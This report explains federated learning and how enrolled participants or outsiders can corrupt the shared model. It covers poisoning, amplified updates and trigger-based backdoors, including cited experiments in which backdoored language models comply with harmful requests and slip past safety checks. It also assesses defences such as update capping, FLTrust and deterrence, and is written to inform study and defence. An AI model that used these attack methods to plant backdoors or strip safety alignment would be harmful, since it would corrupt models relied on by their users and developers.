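# Deterring misbehaviour by participants and outsiders in large-scale federated training

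## How federated training works and who can interfere with it

Federated training, better known as federated learning, lets many owners of data train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. A coordinating server sends participants copies of the model. They train their copies on their own data and send back only the changes, which the server combines into a new shared model. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016 for models that run on phones. Google has since trained next-word prediction and emoji suggestion this way, and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions groups that train on medical records from several hospitals or payment data from several banks.

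The arrangement protects the data, but it also means that only the participant knows what went into the change it sends. A participant can send false changes to damage the model (poisoning), plant a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off (a backdoor), or collect the reward without doing the training. A single round of training shows why such misbehaviour is hard to stop.

### One round of federated averaging

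*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current model. If the participants are phones, it picks from those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, so that the owners notice nothing.

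Each selected participant then trains the model on its own data. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model predicts a given set of examples. The participant calculates the direction of change in the parameters that reduces the loss on its data fastest, moves them a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times, often going through its data more than once. Finally, it subtracts the parameters it received from those it ended with and sends the difference, called its update, to the server.

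The server now combines what it has received. In the notation of Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, slightly simplified, the rule is:

G_t = G_(t−1) + Σ w_i × update_i

Here t is the round number, G_(t−1) is the shared model that the server sent out, and G_t is the new one. The server adds up (Σ) the contributions of the round's participants, indexed by i. The weight w_i is participant i's share of all the training examples held by the round's participants, so the weights sum to 1 and a participant with more data gets a larger weight.

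Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 2.00, and three honest participants hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After local training they send updates of +0.50, +0.20 and −0.10. The weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.05, so the new parameter is 2.05. The third participant did nothing wrong; its update was negative because its data differ from the others'. The literature calls such uneven data "non-IID". But if the first participant had sent +50 instead of +0.50, the parameter would have jumped to 7.00, and nothing in the formula would have prevented it. The server also has to trust the first participant's claim to hold 100 examples, because it has never seen them.

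Every round begins with the server sending out one common model, because averaging separately trained models can fail if they start from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average of the two models was bad when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

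The method is attractive because it needs few messages. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with having participants report back after every step. They did this by having participants do more work between messages, but the server cannot watch that work.

Plain averaging remains the norm. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators from industry and universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, and the list shows no security guarantee for 11 of them.

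### Phones, institutions and strangers' computers

How much one dishonest participant matters depends a good deal on who takes part. Cross-device training runs on consumer devices. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) put the typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for a round. The server keeps no list of names and generally treats each device as new.

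Daly and colleagues report that a recent training run for a Japanese model in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. Of 35.5 million available devices, 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average. Under these conditions, a dishonest phone has very few chances to do harm, but the server also has very few chances to detect it.

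Cross-silo training joins between two and about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals and banks, and the server can address each one by name. All of them usually take part in every round (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding FL Defenses*). An attacker who controls one phone among millions may have little effect, but one who controls one hospital out of five can influence the model throughout training.

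More recently, separate owners of powerful computers have trained a single language model together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose training was open to anyone with at least eight high-end graphics processors. Earlier runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience had admitted only approved participants. In each round of Covenant-72B, a mean of 24.4 participants submitted updates, and 16.9 of these updates were averaged into the model. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run.

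The mathematics is close to that of federated averaging. Each participant trains for 30 steps, compresses its update more than 146-fold and publishes it. The update is called a "pseudo-gradient" and has the opposite sign (old parameters minus new ones). But the data are now public web text, and the organisers assign each participant a portion, so a checker can know what the participant was supposed to train on. This is impossible with a hospital's records, and the choice of countermeasures described later depends on this difference.

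Some training runs split the model itself across machines, as well as the work. In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics processors, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Each machine held one of seven consecutive stages of the model and passed its intermediate results to the next stage. A dishonest machine in such a chain can corrupt those results as well as its own update. *SENTINEL* (2026) is the first comprehensive study of the weaknesses specific to this layout, and it presents a set of attacks that interrupt training.

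In Google's new system, described by Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data and a server trains the model inside a trusted execution environment. This hardware shields data from the machine's operator and can prove to others which program is running. Phone owners therefore have no local training to skip or falsify, but they can still encrypt and upload false data. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Covenant-72B.

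### What the server can no longer check

In an ordinary data centre, the operator owns both the data and the machines. It can read the examples and discard mislabelled ones, shuffle examples between machines, or give two machines the same task and compare the answers. In federated training, the operator loses most of these options. Avent and colleagues write of "private, uninspectable datasets" and note that defences that clean the data or repeat work across machines generally assume access to data that the server does not have. The server cannot see the computation either. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which draws on production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, reports that verifying participants' work can still be difficult.

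Many defences have the server compare the updates with one another. But honest updates also differ, as the example with three participants shows. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients will send unusual updates, and a rule that rejects whatever looks odd will reject them. This is a false positive, an honest participant wrongly flagged as dishonest, and it deprives the model of data that no other participant could supply.

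Often the server should not see the individual updates either, because they can reveal users' data. McMahan and colleagues observe that, with a simple model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of an update computed on all of a user's text reveal exactly which words that user has typed. A curious or compromised server could read those words from the update. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The protocol also prevents the server from seeing who sent what, which is the main way that distrust of the server affects the control of participants.

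Anyone who has the model can still test it. Developers test candidate models on standard datasets and on devices that took no part in the training, and they release new models in stages so that they can withdraw a bad one. These tests will catch a model that has become generally worse. They can easily miss a backdoor, which leaves performance on normal inputs intact, and they do not reveal which participant was responsible.

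### Who can interfere

An insider is an enrolled participant who misbehaves, and an outsider is an attacker who is not legitimately enrolled. The table shows what each can reach. It builds on the threat models of Avent and colleagues and on *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which covers the process from enrolment to the release of the model.

| Who | What they see | What they can change | Likely motives |
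|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Their own data; the shared model in every round they join | Their data, training and update; their claims about data and effort | Sabotage, unearned reward, advantage over a competitor, curiosity about others' data |
| Outsider who breaks into a participant's device | Whatever that participant sees | Whatever that participant can change | Sabotage, theft of data or model |
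| Outsider who joins under false identities (Sybil identities) | The shared model whenever the server selects one of the identities | Several updates at once, coordinated with each other | Sabotage, several rewards for one machine |
| Outsider on the network | Traffic between participants and server, readable if encryption is missing or broken | Messages in transit, if nothing protects their integrity | Curiosity, sabotage |
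| Server operator | All updates, or only their sum under secure aggregation | The choice of participants, the combination of updates, the shared model, the verdict on who cheated | Curiosity, saving on rewards |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers, and its parameters if the user breaks into a device that stores it | Only the inputs | Evading the model's decisions, copying it |

Some parties in the table follow the protocol. Security researchers call a party "honest but curious" if it does everything asked of it but also studies what it receives. Such a participant sends good updates, so inspecting updates will not find it.

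Participants can misbehave for profit even before training starts. Li and colleagues describe some who exaggerate their computing power or data to be selected, and others who overstate their costs at the end to claim a larger payment. Competition is mostly a concern in cross-silo training, where the members may be rivals in the same market. For example, a bank could want a fraud detector trained with other banks' data but prefer to contribute as little as possible to improving theirs.

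An attacker's motive determines what would change their mind. Somebody who skips the training to save on electricity will weigh the saving against the risk. A saboteur who gains from something outside the system, such as the failure of a competitor's product, may care little about losing a reward. Faulty software and wrong labels can also damage a model unintentionally, and to the server an accident may look just like an attack.

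Another reason to include the server operator in the table is that it decides which updates count and who gets paid, so it could accuse an honest participant in order to keep the money. Any penalty scheme therefore has to give participants some protection against the operator.

### Preventing, tolerating, detecting and deterring

There are four ways to respond to all this, and the literature often runs them together under the word "defence".

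Preventing misbehaviour means making it impossible, or at least much harder. An organiser can admit only known institutions. It can also require proof from trusted hardware on the participant's side that the participant ran the prescribed program, as Intel's OpenFL system does. Agora's gatekeeper checks the software of every machine that tries to join. These checks cover the program much better than the data, because a participant can run the correct program on false examples.

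Tolerating misbehaviour means accepting that some updates will be false and limiting their effect. The server might replace the average with a median, or shrink any unusually large update. In the example above, capping the size of each update at 1 would have reduced the +50 to +1 and made the new parameter 2.10, close to the honest result. The server doesn't need to know who cheated, or whether anyone did, but a cheater loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

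Detection tries to establish whether an update or a participant is dishonest. It can be hard to distinguish from tolerating, because many methods drop suspicious updates. In the classification by Khan and colleagues, the Krum rule discards whole updates that differ markedly from the rest, while FLDetector scores participants for suspicion and removes those it flags as malicious from the training. Mistakenly discarding an honest update wastes one contribution, but expelling an honest participant loses all its future contributions and may well start a dispute, so detection needs better evidence.

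To deter is to make misbehaviour a bad bet, so that a participant who could cheat decides against it. Suppose that cheating brings a gain g if it goes unnoticed and a loss L if it comes to light, and that the chance of discovery is p. Cheating loses money on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × g

If the gain is $10 and the organiser catches one cheat in twenty, the loss has to exceed $190. If it catches half of them, the loss only has to exceed $10. Deterrence therefore depends on detection, but the organiser can miss many cheats as long as the penalty is large enough and participants believe it will be imposed. The penalty may be a lost reward, exclusion, a lawsuit or the confiscation of a deposit. Avent and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the server, which they suggest could be "trusted-but-verified". It would be able to deviate, but detection would be so likely that its operator would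 risk its reputation and perhaps its legal standing. They also mention deposits for participants, at that time as a way to penalise dropping out in the middle of a round.

Penalties only work on participants who can be identified and have something to lose. A hospital can be named, and it has a contract and a reputation to protect. The anonymous owner of a graphics processor can lose only the money at stake in the run, and excluding them achieves little if new identities are easy to create. In cross-device systems, the server cannot identify a returning phone, so the phone's owner has almost nothing to lose, and these systems have to rely mainly on prevention and tolerance.

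## How enrolled participants corrupt the shared model

Suppose ten participants with equal weights train a model with a single parameter. Nine send updates of +1 and the tenth sends −20. The sum is −11, so the average is −1.1, and the model moves in the opposite direction to the nine participants' updates.

The tenth participant could have produced any other average just as easily. To make the average U when the other nine updates add up to S, it sends 10 × U − S. For an average of −1.1 that is −11 − 9 = −20, and for an average of +500 it is 4,991. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest participant can dictate the result of any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Their proof is the same calculation, written for long lists of numbers.

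The proof assumes an attacker who knows everybody else's updates, which a real participant normally doesn't. Without that knowledge, the attacker has less precise control, but a large enough number will still move the average roughly where the attacker wants it. The server could give the dishonest participant a weight of zero, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that it would first have to know which participant that is. In federated averaging, a participant can also gain influence by exaggerating its number of examples.

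An update of −20 among nine updates of +1 is easy to spot, and a server with access to individual updates can combine them using a more robust rule than the average. Much of the research since 2017 concerns attacks that are harder to detect.

### False data and fabricated updates

In data poisoning, a participant runs the prescribed training correctly but on false examples, such as pictures of cats labelled "dog". In model poisoning, the participant manipulates the update itself, for example by training towards a goal of its own or multiplying the result before sending it.

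Data poisoning is usually weaker than model poisoning, in which participants fabricate the update itself. A participant who only falsifies data still has to produce the update by the normal procedure, with the normal number of steps, and the server then averages it with many honest ones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning and compared it with data poisoning. One experiment used a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, with about 80,000 participants, of whom the server picked 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. With fabricated updates, 8 dishonest participants were enough to make it do so half of the time, whereas its accuracy on ordinary text was at most 20%. With false data alone, the attacker needed 400 participants according to the paper's introduction,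 or 2.5% of them (about 2,000) according to its results section. In a second experiment, on image recognition, an attacker with 1% of the participants did as well by model poisoning as one with 20% did by data poisoning.

An auditor who repeats a participant's computation on the same data will detect a fabricated update, but will miss data poisoning, because the participant computed the update correctly from false data. Detecting data poisoning requires knowing what the data should have been.

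### Visible damage and hidden behaviour

Some attackers want to make the model worse or prevent training from producing one at all. They can send random numbers or reverse the direction of an honest update. If they succeed, the model's accuracy visibly falls or training never converges.

A backdoor is meant to go unnoticed until an input contains its trigger. In some attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to the input, for example as a pattern of pixels or a nonsense word. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly used triggers that occur naturally. One of their image models classified green cars as birds but recognised other cars correctly, and one of their word models completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Natural triggers can be more dangerous because ordinary users set them off without the attacker having to alter the input.

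A backdoor can survive averaging with many honest updates if the participant planting it sends a large enough change. Suppose a model has two parameters: A affects ordinary inputs, and B matters only when the backdoor's trigger is present. Honest participants have no examples with the trigger, so their updates leave B almost unchanged. The malicious participant, one in ten, sends the same update for A as everyone else. If it sends a change of +1 for B, the average is only about +0.1 and the backdoor is weak. If it sends +10, the average is about +1 and the backdoor has its full effect.

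The attacker therefore benefits from both amplification and a lack of opposition. Opposition is weakest late in training, when the model has learned what all the participants' data have in common. The honest updates then reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data, which mostly cancel out. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one dishonest participant in a single round could immediately raise the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's accuracy on its normal task.

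Real models don't separate their parameters this neatly, but the word-prediction model came close. About 94% of its parameters described individual words, and each participant changed only those for words that occurred in its own data. If the trigger was a rare phrase, hardly any participants besides the attacker changed the parameters the attack relied on.

The same example shows why ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor. The tests contain few or no inputs with the trigger, so they measure A but not B. Large neural networks also have spare capacity. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted ten backdoors at once, each reached a success rate of at least 90%, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point. They write that the usual measures of quality show how well a model has learned its main task "but not what *else* it has learned".

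### Why backdoors fade

After the dishonest participant stops sending updates, updates from honest participants keep changing the parameters a little in every round. Honest data does not reinforce the backdoor, so these updates gradually overwrite it where they change the parameters that encode it. The same effect occurs in networks that learn one task after another, where researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

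How fast the shared model forgets a backdoor depends on the trigger and on when the backdoor was inserted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor tied to a common phrase faded sooner than one tied to an unusual phrase, probably because the common phrase also appeared in honest participants' data. Even so, a fairly poor backdoor of this kind remained effective for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted very early disappeared quickly because honest updates were still large and consistent with each other, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. An attacker can also participate repeatedly, and controlling fewer than 1% of the participants was enough to stop the model from forgetting the backdoor.

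Models in live systems often continue to train while in use, so Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) warn in *Neurotoxin* that a backdoor may fade before the model reaches its users. But with a small modification, they doubled the lifetime of the best existing backdoors in tests on ten language and image tasks. It would be unwise to rely on fading alone, but it does force the attacker to act late or repeatedly, which defenders can exploit with random audits.

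In language models, it is less clear whether a backdoor that fades has been removed. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a dishonest server that plants advertisements in a question-answering model. When participants trained the finished model a little further on their own honest data, the backdoor gradually weakened. Its trigger was a meaning rather than a rare word, which may have helped weaken it, since honest data can touch on the same meaning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, concludes that later safety training deactivates backdoors rather than eliminating them. If so, a backdoor that no longer responds in tests may still be dormant in the model.

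### Fine-tuning a language model together

Most federated work on language models starts from a finished open model, which the participants fine-tune, or adapt to their needs, with their own examples. They usually train only a small set of additional parameters to save effort. Attackers in this setting often target the model's safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

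The attack can be very simple. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with ten participants over 100 rounds. Three of the ten poisoned only their training data, using harmful questions with helpful answers and no trigger. The researchers then gave the model a standard set of harmful requests and had another model judge whether the responses were safe. When all participants were honest and used conversations from the LMSYS-Chat dataset, 66% of the responses were safe. With three dishonest participants, the figure fell to 26% or 11%, depending on where the harmful examples came from. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions hardly changed (4.19 before, 4.14 and 4.19 after). Results were similar with 50 and 100 participants when 30% were dishonest.

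The attack was stealthy because honest and dishonest participants were teaching the model nearly the same thing, to answer the question in detail. But the server could easily repair the damage by training the final model for another 500 steps on 1,000 safe and ordinary examples. This raised the share of safe responses from 26% to as much as 84%, compared with 66% without any attack. Ordinary safety tests can find this kind of damage because it shows up in responses to harmful requests without any trigger.

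Honest participants can also corrupt the shared model, because they may train on text from public platforms or crowdsourcing where an outsider has planted poisoned examples. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated this with Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B and ten honest participants. When 10% of everybody's data contained the backdoor, it worked in 93% to more than 99% of cases. With 2%, it still worked in over 70%, and accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly. Deterrence can do little here, because the participants who sent the harmful updates did nothing wrong and the culprit isn't enrolled.

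The poisoned examples were much less effective when only a few participants had them. With one participant in ten holding them, still at a rate of 10%, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with more than 60% when four in ten did. This is because averaging dilutes a single poisoned update, but several that push in the same direction add up.

A single dishonest participant can corrupt the shared model, as Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Ghost in the Cloud*. Their participant trained on bad data and designed its training so that the backdoor would survive and the update would look normal. In experiments on three safety-aligned language models, the trigger made the shared model comply with harmful requests 80% of the time, and the model performed no worse on its intended task. An earlier workshop version by Tang and colleagues, which names LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 as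 the models, reported a success rate above 70% for "a few attackers".

The server in these experiments could reject updates that did badly on the task and test whether each uploaded model gave harmful answers to harmful questions. Tang and colleagues found that these two checks work well against crude attacks, but the detection rate for the attack with a trigger was 7%. The server cannot include an unknown trigger in its test questions, and without the trigger the model refuses to answer them, as it should.

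These success rates vary by model and method. In the widest comparison, *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five known backdoor methods on three models, with ten participants, up to four of them dishonest, over 20 rounds of plain averaging. In one set of tests, the trigger was meant to make the model respond with negative sentiment. The five methods succeeded in 44% to 92% of cases on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 18% to 52% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 7% to 38% on Mistral-7B. Without the trigger, LLaMA showed the behaviour in at most 3% of cases, so these were genuine backdoors.

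When the attack aimed to make LLaMA answer forbidden questions, the trigger made little difference. The model complied in 43% to 57% of cases with the trigger and in 40% to 47% without it. The attack had weakened the model's refusals in general, much as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, and a test without the trigger would have shown this.

Chen, Xu and colleagues write that uneven data make plain averaging more vulnerable, but their figures mostly show the opposite, with an average attack success rate of 56% for the most uneven data and between 62% and 73% in the other settings. They also report a perplexity of about 256,000 for plain averaging. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a usable model of this size would normally score in the tens or lower. The experiments are therefore good evidence that triggers work, but poor evidence that the model is otherwise unharmed,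 which the other studies support better.

### Learning from one another's answers

Participants can also train language models together without exchanging updates. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the model learns to prefer those that score above the average for that question. This method suits joint training because participants only have to exchange the answers, and each then updates its own copy of the model.

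The scoring has a similar weakness here, even though there is no average of updates to distort. An answer to a maths problem gets a single score, usually for the correct result in the correct format, and this score applies to every word of the answer. If a dishonest participant submits a correct solution with extra text in the explanation, the honest participants' models learn that text along with the solution.

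In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested whether one dishonest participant out of four could corrupt the others' models, using 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models. The dishonest participant tried to teach the other models to repeat a meaningless phrase, give a false sum (2 + 2 = 5), use an unknown software library in their programs, or write needlessly long answers. In the most successful case, the honest models produced the unwanted content in up to 100% of their answers within 50 iterations. Withholding the correct solutions didn't help, because the dishonest participant could usually work them out by taking its own model's most frequent answer.

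The researchers also tested two defences. The first requires all participants to have identical models. Each participant checks whether every token (a word or part of a word) in an incoming answer is among the 50 that its own model ranks as most likely at that point. In the second, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters checks each answer for anything wrong or malicious.

| What the dishonest participant taught | Effect without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
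|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless phrase | In almost 100% of honest models' answers | Effective | Effective |
| Unknown software library | In over 50% | Effective | Effective |
| False sum | In about 90% | Ineffective | Effective only after about 50 iterations, when the models unlearned it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Ineffective | Ineffective |

The likelihood check probably missed the false sum because "5" is a plausible enough continuation for a small model. The long answers were correct and came from the trained model itself, so neither defence caught them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a separate length limit for each task.

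In a separate test, the judge model accepted under 2% of the answers with the false sum and under 4% of those with the phrase, but only about 75% of good, honest solutions. A false-positive rate of about 25% may be tolerable when the only consequence is a lost answer, but it would be a poor basis for fining anyone. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions, but also 37% of those with the phrase. None of the attacks was designed with these defences in mind, so a determined attacker might do better than the table suggests.

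A small dishonest minority can achieve more when each participant picks its own questions and writes all the answers to them. The attack then loses little of its strength as the dishonest share falls, because the false answers are not mixed with honest answers to the same questions. If everyone instead contributes a few answers to every question, the attack fails once the dishonest share is very low.

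### Holding one slice of the model

When participants each hold a slice of the model, as in the Agora run, a machine in the middle of the chain receives only intermediate numbers, not the input or output text. *Backdoor in the Middle*, an article by Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, says that this can create a false sense of safety.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental attack by a participant who held the second of four slices of LLaMA-3.2 1B Instruct. While the group fine-tuned the model on financial conversations, this participant altered its own slice. Afterwards, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the attack's trigger. Fine-tuning without the attack also weakened the model's safety, but the model then complied with only about 20%. The model learned its financial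 task almost as well as it did without the attack. Earlier attacks on models split this way were noticeable because they disrupted training, but this one did not show up in the usual training curves.

The attacker was the only participant holding its slice of the model, so no honest updates diluted its changes, as they would in federated averaging. In a run like Agora, many machines work on the same stage, and combining their updates should weaken the effect of any one of them. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this or any defence during training, and their model was small. The attacker also had to know the original model and which part of it the slice covered. In open projects the original model is public, and an attacker could prepare for every possible slice with extra work.

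After additional safety training of the whole model, the trigger still worked for about 60% of harmful requests. The same training erased a cruder version of the attack, which had caused a visible jump in the model's error at the start. The 60% result is poor compared with the almost complete recovery that Ye and colleagues achieved against an attack without a trigger. The likely reason is that safety training corrects only the responses it elicits, and it never elicits the harmful ones without the trigger.

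## How many dishonest participants it takes in practice

In many of the experiments described so far, a tenth or more of the participants were dishonest. A tenth could mean one hospital in a group of ten, or millions of phones if the participants are users of a popular phone keyboard. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could control that many phones, or would need to.

### The case that phones are hard to poison

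*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made the first strong case that deployed systems are hard to poison. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the largest such systems. The team points out that earlier attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants, and earlier defences assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

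Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning, which only requires putting false data on the device, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires control of its software. They consider larger attacks impractical because an attacker would have to buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, pay for access to phones that someone else has infected, or infect phones through a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the targeted app. Anyone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. These limits are estimates from surveys and expert discussions, not counts of compromised phones, and they depend on the operator keeping out false identities, which would cost far less than phones.

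The team then simulated attacks that aim to make the model generally worse. With plain averaging and no defence, the accuracy was:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of participants use false data | 0.01% fabricate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different losses for handwriting, about 5 points for false data and 2 for fabricated updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Capping the size of each update kept the loss below one point in most tests, even with 1% of participants dishonest. The false-data attacks relied on each dishonest participant having 20,000 to 50,000 examples, compared with about 20 to 50 for an honest one, so the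 team also recommends limiting how much data each participant can contribute.

But some of the losses from fabricated updates are not small. The same researchers describe a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant, and add that an operator might never notice it because they can't know what accuracy the model could have reached.

Their way of scoring attacks also hides damage, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, a fabricated update stops all further learning as soon as the server selects its sender. In the handwriting test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% are dishonest, that is three or four participants. The server would pick one of them about once in 200 rounds, with about a 92% chance of doing so at least once during the run. The accuracy in the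 table may therefore largely reflect the model before the server first picked a dishonest participant. An operator who tests every version could go back to the best one, but would have to do so each time the server picked a dishonest participant again.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, which can take very few participants. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 dishonest participants out of about 80,000 made the backdoor work half the time. That is 0.01%, the proposed limit for model poisoning.

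### How often a dishonest participant gets a turn

If the server picks only some of the participants for each round, an attacker has to wait to be picked. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants are dishonest and the server picks 10 at random. The first one it picks is honest with a probability of 90/100. If the first is honest, the second is honest with a probability of 89/99, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 0.33, the chance that all ten are honest, so the server picks at least one dishonest participant in about 67% of rounds.

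Chen and colleagues use a very different figure to argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger. Each participant has a one-in-ten chance of being selected in any round, so its chance of being selected in five given rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which they call "almost impossible".

Both figures are correct, but an attacker who controls ten participants doesn't need the same one every time. The chance that at least one of the ten takes part in each of five given rounds is 0.67 to the power of five, or about 13%. On average, the attacker would wait about 20 rounds for such a run, whereas a participant acting alone would wait about 111,000. The relevant figure depends on what the attack requires:

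| What the attack requires | Chance, with 10 of 100 dishonest and 10 picked |
|---|---|
| One dishonest update in a given round | 67% |
| A dishonest update from anyone in five given rounds in a row | 13% |
| At least four dishonest participants in a given round | 0.8% |
| One particular participant in five given rounds in a row | 0.001% |

The 67% figure matters for a backdoor that a single large update can plant late in training. It also matters for keeping a backdoor in place or accuracy low, because the attacker only has to return before honest updates repair the damage. The 0.001% figure matters only if the attack depends on one device being present throughout.

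Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 participants to have a 99% chance of getting at least four dishonest ones into a round. This is about right for an attack that has to succeed in a particular round. An attacker who can wait needs far fewer, since with ten dishonest participants, about four rounds in 500 would include at least four of them.

### Tests with random selection

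Chen and colleagues tested six known backdoor attacks in this setting, with 1 to 10 dishonest participants out of 100. The tasks covered images, text and tables, and the server used plain averaging without a defence. In the realistic condition, participants had uneven data, and their devices and connections varied. They scored each attack by its average success over the last tenth of the rounds, because success in the final round alone can be due to chance.

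When data and devices were uniform, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the realistic condition, the results depended heavily on the task. On hospital records, an attack triggered by rare inputs still worked, while three others did much worse regardless of the number of dishonest participants. On shopping records, one attack did well at only one level of dishonest participation, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed there too, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and on both text datasets. Adding dishonest participants did not reliably make an attack stronger.

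This is good evidence that success in a simplified simulation doesn't carry over to every real task, but weaker evidence about the effect of random selection, because the two conditions, as the paper defines them, differ in data, devices and connections. The researchers also ruled out multiplying updates because, they said, it visibly harms the model, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done it late in training without such harm. They published results only for backdoors, so we can't tell from their study whether Shejwalkar and colleagues were right about attacks on general accuracy.

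Honest participants' training settings can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) reviewed 15 leading papers and found that researchers often chose these settings ad hoc. In the published test of one strong attack, A3FL, the honest participants' step size dropped sharply just as the attack began, so they corrected less of the damage. With better settings and no other defence, the period after the attack in which the backdoor still worked at least half the time was 98.6% shorter, while normal accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The server usually chooses these settings, so an operator can improve them without knowing who is dishonest.

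*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that 10% dishonest participants reliably planted a lasting backdoor in an image classifier. With 15% or 25%, the attack worked almost every time, and honest updates did not dilute the backdoor after the attackers stopped. A share of 10% can therefore be enough, at least on some tasks, but it is a thousand times the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones whose software the attacker controls.

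### Attackers who do not coordinate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, reject the view that plain averaging is enough. They studied attackers who all aim to lower the model's accuracy but never communicate, as if malware had infected many devices and acted independently on each. In the main tests, 20% of participants were dishonest.

Under plain averaging, accuracy fell from 95% to about 14% on handwritten digits and from 87% to 10% on photographs, no better than guessing among the ten categories. In a test with 10,000 participants, of whom the server picked 1% per round, accuracy on shopping records fell from 75% to about 4%. Three older attacks did slightly more damage in that test, so against plain averaging the new attack's main advantage is that it needs no coordination.

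The attack also got past most of the defences Mouri and colleagues tried. On handwritten digits, 5% dishonest participants were enough to defeat five of them. The most reliable defence was FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small dataset of its own and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own update. With FLTrust, the new attack never reduced accuracy by more than 9 points. Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever an operator can collect such a dataset, but the data have to be representative. When they were badly skewed, accuracy on shopping records fell from 74% to 62%. Where no such dataset is available and fewer than 20% of participants are dishonest, they recommend Multi-Krum, which averages only updates that lie close to many others. At exactly 20%, Multi-Krum lost 40 points of accuracy in the test with 10,000 participants.

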